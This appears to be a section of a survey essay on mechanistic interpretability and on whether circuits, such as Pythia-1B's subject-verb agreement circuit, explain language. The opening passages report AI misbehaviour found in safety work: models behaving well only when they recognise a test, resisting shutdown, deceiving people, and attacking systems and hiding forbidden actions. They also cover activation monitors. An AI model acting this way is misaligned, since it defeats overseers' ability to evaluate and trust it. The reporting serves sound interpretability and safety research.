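By the time neurons returned, one of the largest interpretability teams had already stopped aiming for complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards that goal. It considered near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, for these reasons among others:

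- Superposition, especially across layers, makes the units hard to separate.
- The errors of learned dictionaries show no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves after an ablation, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, so the results of interventions are hard to read.
- Models now hold long conversations and use tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated than a single prediction.

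If Goodfire is right about neurons, the first two obstacles shrink, but the other two remain because they do not depend on whether the unit is a neuron or a feature.

The team also thought it had measured progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and in hindsight could not say how useful a lower error was. It now starts from a "proxy task", a concrete problem whose solution would show progress towards making advanced AI safe, and tries the simplest methods first. It admires an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and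 it worked at least as well as autoencoder features. One might find a direction for grammatical number in a similar way, from "the key" and "the keys".

Google DeepMind still studies model internals. It uses probes as monitors that need little compute, investigates why models resist being shut down or deceive people, and considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. It describes complete reverse engineering as one uncertain approach among several and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it, but it wants to judge that work, too, by results on tasks.

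Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team changed its priorities mainly because safety work needs interpretability now. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. Meanwhile, Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The team now concentrates on research that should help within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words, and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models reason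 and generalise, at several levels of detail.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second reconstructs the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without writing this down.

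The training rewards a description only for helping the second model rebuild the vector, so a fluent description can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

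## What kind of explanation a located mechanism gives

Even if researchers could interpret every neuron in Pythia-1B's agreement circuit, it would still be unclear what they had explained. An attribution graph for the Dallas question explains one output. The circuit Yao and colleagues found explains part of one model's ability, because it works on new kinds of sentence. Linguists want to know how children learn agreement, how people produce it and why languages have it. Since about 2024, philosophers, linguists and interpretability researchers have argued over whether circuits bear on these larger questions.

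*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. A circuit found in a finished model is narrow on the last two axes because it describes one model at one point in its training, and only further tests can show whether it holds more widely. An agreement circuit also explains only why "are" scores higher than "is", not why the model predicts a verb.

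### The case for interventions

Millière and Buckner argue that a mechanistic explanation has to identify a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation that makes them produce the behaviour. A complete mathematical description of a network would be accurate but would not do this. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot have some ability because it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Those descriptions fit every language model, so they cannot explain how a particular one chooses a verb.

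A high benchmark score may come from memorised text. New sentences can rule out simple memorisation, as the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues did, but several mechanisms could still produce the same answers.

Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On his account, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or its probability, while every other variable stays fixed. Activation patching is close to such an intervention, but it usually lets later parts of the model change in response. When Yao and colleagues patched head 7 in layer 13, part of the effect passed through neurons in layer 14, so the head is partly an indirect cause of the verb form.

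Millière and Buckner list three criteria for an activation to represent grammatical number: it carries information about number, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent the number. A probe tests only the first. Patching tests the second, if the effect does not come merely from pushing the model into an abnormal state. Researchers have paid less attention to the third. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the number units rarely misrepresented the subject's number, even when the model got the verb wrong.

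Behavioural tests are still useful alongside interventions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that carefully chosen edge cases can rule out algorithms. "The toys that the boy" is one such edge case. The paper also notes that nobody can tell what a part does without observing its effect on the output.

### One true decomposition or several

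The parts in a mechanistic explanation can be neurons or attention heads, but Williams and colleagues argue that they can also be abstract or spread over many components. They think it is a mistake to search for a network's one true decomposition. Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a single step when they study a brain circuit and as a mechanism made of ion channels when they study the cell, and neither description is more real than the other. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

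Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take nearly the opposite view, that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the ideal version the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Most faithfulness scores for circuits are weaker because they compare only outputs.

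Layer-by-layer matching is a better standard than matching outputs, but it may still leave more than one explanation. In causal abstraction, for example, researchers must choose how to translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms for XOR that both aligned perfectly with the same tiny network.

A description in terms of heads and one in terms of directions can both be true of the same pathway, but other descriptions conflict. For example, "this head carries the subject's number" and "this head carries the first noun's number" predict different results when someone patches the head in "The toys that the boy", so at most one of them is right.

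Williams and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "feature" that researchers often treat as one. The *vehicle* is the part of the network that represents something, such as a direction in the residual stream. The *content* is what it represents, such as plural number. Researchers can find the right vehicle and still be wrong about its content, which was the risk with the entailment subspace that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT.

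### Tacit knowledge

English speakers follow the agreement rule without being able to state it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes that language models can have a similar kind of knowledge, called *tacit* knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up. It merely *conforms* to the rule if its answers fit. Tacit knowledge lies between these. The system stores no statement of the rule, but one internal cause, which Davies calls a causal common factor, produces a whole pattern of related answers.

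The philosopher W. V. Quine objected to talk of unspoken rules because many sets of rules fit the same behaviour. Davies's definition offers a way to choose between them because it concerns causes inside the system. Budding gives the example of a small network that has learned which cities various tourist attractions are in. If one internal factor causes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, changing that factor should change all of those answers without affecting answers about the Brandenburg Gate. But if the network has memorised the answer to each question separately, changing one stored answer should affect only that question.

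The same test works for agreement. Imagine two models that both give the answers in the second column below. One has a separate memory for each sentence beginning, and the other has a single signal for a plural subject. A researcher changes the first model's memory for "The keys to the cabinet" and switches the second model's signal from plural to singular.

| Words so far | Both models before | Separate memories, after | Shared signal, after |
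|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The boys near the car | are | are | is |
| The dogs | are | are | is |
| Paris is the capital of | France | France | France |

The last row matters as much as the others because a common factor has to affect the whole pattern and little else. Damage to a model's final layer would change all the plural verbs, but it would also change "France", because every answer passes through that layer.

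A perfect result could still mislead, because the separate memories might all work through one neuron that raises the score of "are". Switching off that neuron would then change every plural answer, even though the model had learned no general rule. To rule this out, a researcher has to intervene earlier, before the model has selected a particular word, and test sentence beginnings that it cannot have memorised.

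Pythia-1B passes much of this test because patching its circuit worked in several sentence structures and with new words. Patching worked much less well after an adverb such as "often", so by Davies's standard the circuit is a common cause for a narrower pattern than the one in English grammar books. Researchers have studied the other half of the test less, though in Gemma 2B, changing the number signal hardly affected the other likely next words.

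Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge. He required related inputs to share an identical property that sends them down the same causal path, whereas a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similarity is enough, because a language model represents words with similar meanings close together and so tends to process them alike. This condition is too loose for grammar, because "key" and "keys" are close in meaning but need different verb forms. A shared direction for plural number, like those researchers have found with probes and patching, is closer to what Davies required.

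Budding's evidence concerns factual recall rather than grammar. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited one MLP block in GPT-J, an early language model, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave matching answers to paraphrases of the question, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise or changed the model's answers about other facts. A later study also found that editing other layers worked about as well, so the method may not have located the common factor, which might also extend over several layers. Budding's thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), applies the framework to linguistic behaviour more generally and again finds the evidence promising but preliminary.

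The word "knowledge" is controversial here because a system can have a common factor for plural subjects without having any concept of a subject. Budding sets that question aside, and the causal test does not depend on the answer.

### The linguists' objection

Many linguists think that none of this would explain human language. Bolhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call these models "useless for linguistics" because they need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words. They argue that children need little input and that the human language system readily distinguishes real languages from impossible ones.

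Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, sums up a special journal issue whose contributors almost all agreed that simulating a language is not the same as explaining it. Other critics compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements without explaining them, by adding more and more circles. If a network can approximate any pattern, we can't learn anything about English from its success with the language.

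Chesi, who works in Chomsky's generative tradition, finds this last argument risky. Unrestricted rewriting rules, a tool of early generative grammar, can also express any computation, yet linguists learned a great deal by asking how to restrict them. Chesi also thinks that critics should look for the theory in a model's architecture and training rather than in the trained model. The architecture and training correspond to whatever lets a child acquire a grammar, whereas the trained model resembles the grammar in an adult's head. If this is right, a circuit is comparable to part of an adult's grammar and does not by itself explain learning.

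The most prominent defence of language models comes from Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, but they do not think that models replace linguistic theory. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they call grammatical structure a "real pattern", an abstraction that makes behaviour simpler to predict. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict a person's every movement from atomic physics without knowing that the person wanted coffee. An account of agreement that listed neurons and never mentioned subjects would similarly fail to explain what "keys", "boys" and "landmarks" have in common. Yao and colleagues needed the concepts of subject and number even to choose their sentence pairs.

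Futrell and Mahowald use a relation called c-command to illustrate what interpretability could add. In a syntactic tree, a phrase c-commands its sister and everything inside that sister, as "the girl" c-commands "herself" in "The girl hurt herself". Suppose a single neuron were positive exactly when one word c-commanded another. Linguists could conclude that the relation is useful for processing English and that a learner can acquire it with little built-in knowledge of language. They could also compare it with rival relations and study how a network of simple units stores it. If nobody found such a neuron, the result would be ambiguous, because the method might have missed the relation, or models might not need it even though people do.

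They add that no real experiment would give such a clean result. This is probably right for c-command but too pessimistic in general. Neuron 3793, the plural detector in Pythia-1B, is nearly that clean, although plural number is a much simpler property than c-command, which is a relation between two places in a tree.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald answer 25 commentaries on their article. They argue that being trained on strings doesn't mean a model can represent only strings, since children also learn from a stream of sound and not from syntactic trees. They cite a study in which models learned English faster than every artificially distorted, "impossible" version of it. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian, so it is unclear whether humans find impossible languages harder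 to learn.

Futrell and Mahowald see the success of models as support for theories that base grammar on patterns of use. McCoy objects in a commentary that networks can implement generative theories equally well. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that followed a generative theory of syllables. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. Whether ordinary language models contain anything like generative rules is a question for circuit research. Millière (2026), in another commentary, expects interventions to reveal which algorithms models use. Futrell and Mahowald expect less clear-cut answers, and note that one would not find an exact circuit for each rule in a brain either.

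### How-possibly and how-actually

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of science between *how-possibly* explanations, which show one way something could happen, and *how-actually* explanations, which identify the mechanism that actually produces it.

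Their example of a how-possibly explanation is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Counters of two kinds sit on a grid, and a counter moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Strongly segregated areas appear. The model does not describe any actual city, but it shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice.

Language models can refute claims about necessity in the same way. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models on text in which every verb was right next to its subject. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to the version with "are", although nobody had built the rule into them. A learner therefore does not need to see agreement across intervening words to generalise in this way. Behaviour alone shows only that such generalisation is possible, whereas a circuit in one of these models could show how it happens and could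 rule out a shallow trick that happens to give the right answers.

Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two conditions from Cao and Yamins (2024) that a model must meet to give a how-actually explanation of human language. First, it must take the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour broadly, including their mistakes. Second, its internal states must correspond to the brain's under the kinds of mathematical transformation that researchers use to match one person's brain to another's. Some image-recognition networks come close to meeting both conditions for vision, since their successive layers predict activity at successive stages of the visual system.

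Language models do not yet meet these conditions. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, and most models train on thousands of times more. Reading-time predictions based on a model's word probabilities underestimate how much certain ambiguous sentences slow readers down. Models do predict some brain activity, but a reanalysis attributed much of that success to simple factors such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain's language areas begin and end, so they have no agreed map to compare a circuit with.

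Applied to agreement, the distinction gives these results:

| Claim | What a circuit can contribute | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Simple units can carry a subject's number past an attractor | A working example | Nothing more |
| No learner can acquire agreement without built-in grammar | A counterexample | For claims about children, a model trained on as little text as a child hears |
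| People carry number in a separate signal | A hypothesis | Matching errors, reading times and brain recordings |
| English verbs agree with their subjects | Nothing | Evidence from speakers |

A circuit can both suggest the third claim and help test it. If the mechanism predicts errors that nobody has looked for in people, experimenters can look for them. Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Lakretz and colleagues in which strategies found inside networks led to correct new predictions about human performance. Similar overall scores are much weaker evidence, because they do not show whether people and the model fail on the same sentences. On one set of agreement sentences, for example, people chose the right verb 85% of the time, while GPT-2 was always right after plural subjects and right 79% of the time after singular ones.

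### From one model to the next

An explanation of Pythia-1B that makes no claim about people is still of limited use if it holds only for that model. It could extend to other models because they have the same components, use the same algorithm or learned under the same pressures.

Shared components are the least promising basis for an explanation, because the numbering of attention heads is arbitrary and the leading heads changed even within single training runs of Pythia.

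An algorithm can stay the same when its components change, but its description must be specific enough that some models could fail to fit it. At the coarsest level, every model that handles agreement must take the same steps, so finding them in another model is not informative. "One direction carries number from the subject to the position before the verb" is a more useful description, because another model might use several directions or none. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied differs from Pythia at this level, because it stores number in a memory cell instead of fetching it with attention. The similar number heads found in three Gemma models are better evidence of a shared algorithm, though only within one family.

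The case for shared pressures rests on what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. Different systems that solve a hard problem should end up with similar mechanisms, because a problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, whereas an easy one, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many. Futrell and Mahowald think language is hard in this sense, so they expect some similarity between models and brains.

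According to Futrell and Mahowald, the linguist Philip Resnik doubts that systems solving the same problem will share a mechanism. Language breaks down into very different subproblems, he argues, and even animals with the same problem can solve it differently, as when sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine. That is a good reason to study models, but in giving it they concede that a shared problem does not guarantee a shared mechanism. The principle is also least convincing for agreement alone, which is easy for current models and so might have many solutions.

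Suzuki and Sugawara suggest looking for the same behaviour in models with different architectures and training data, because behaviour they share is less likely to be an accident of one design. Agreement among today's transformers is weaker evidence, since most of them learn from similar web text. Researchers can also alter training, as Ahuja and colleagues did when they trained models on data without any sentences that had words between subject and verb. An explanation based on training can predict that the next model will have a signal for grammatical number, but researchers would still have to examine that model's internals to find it.
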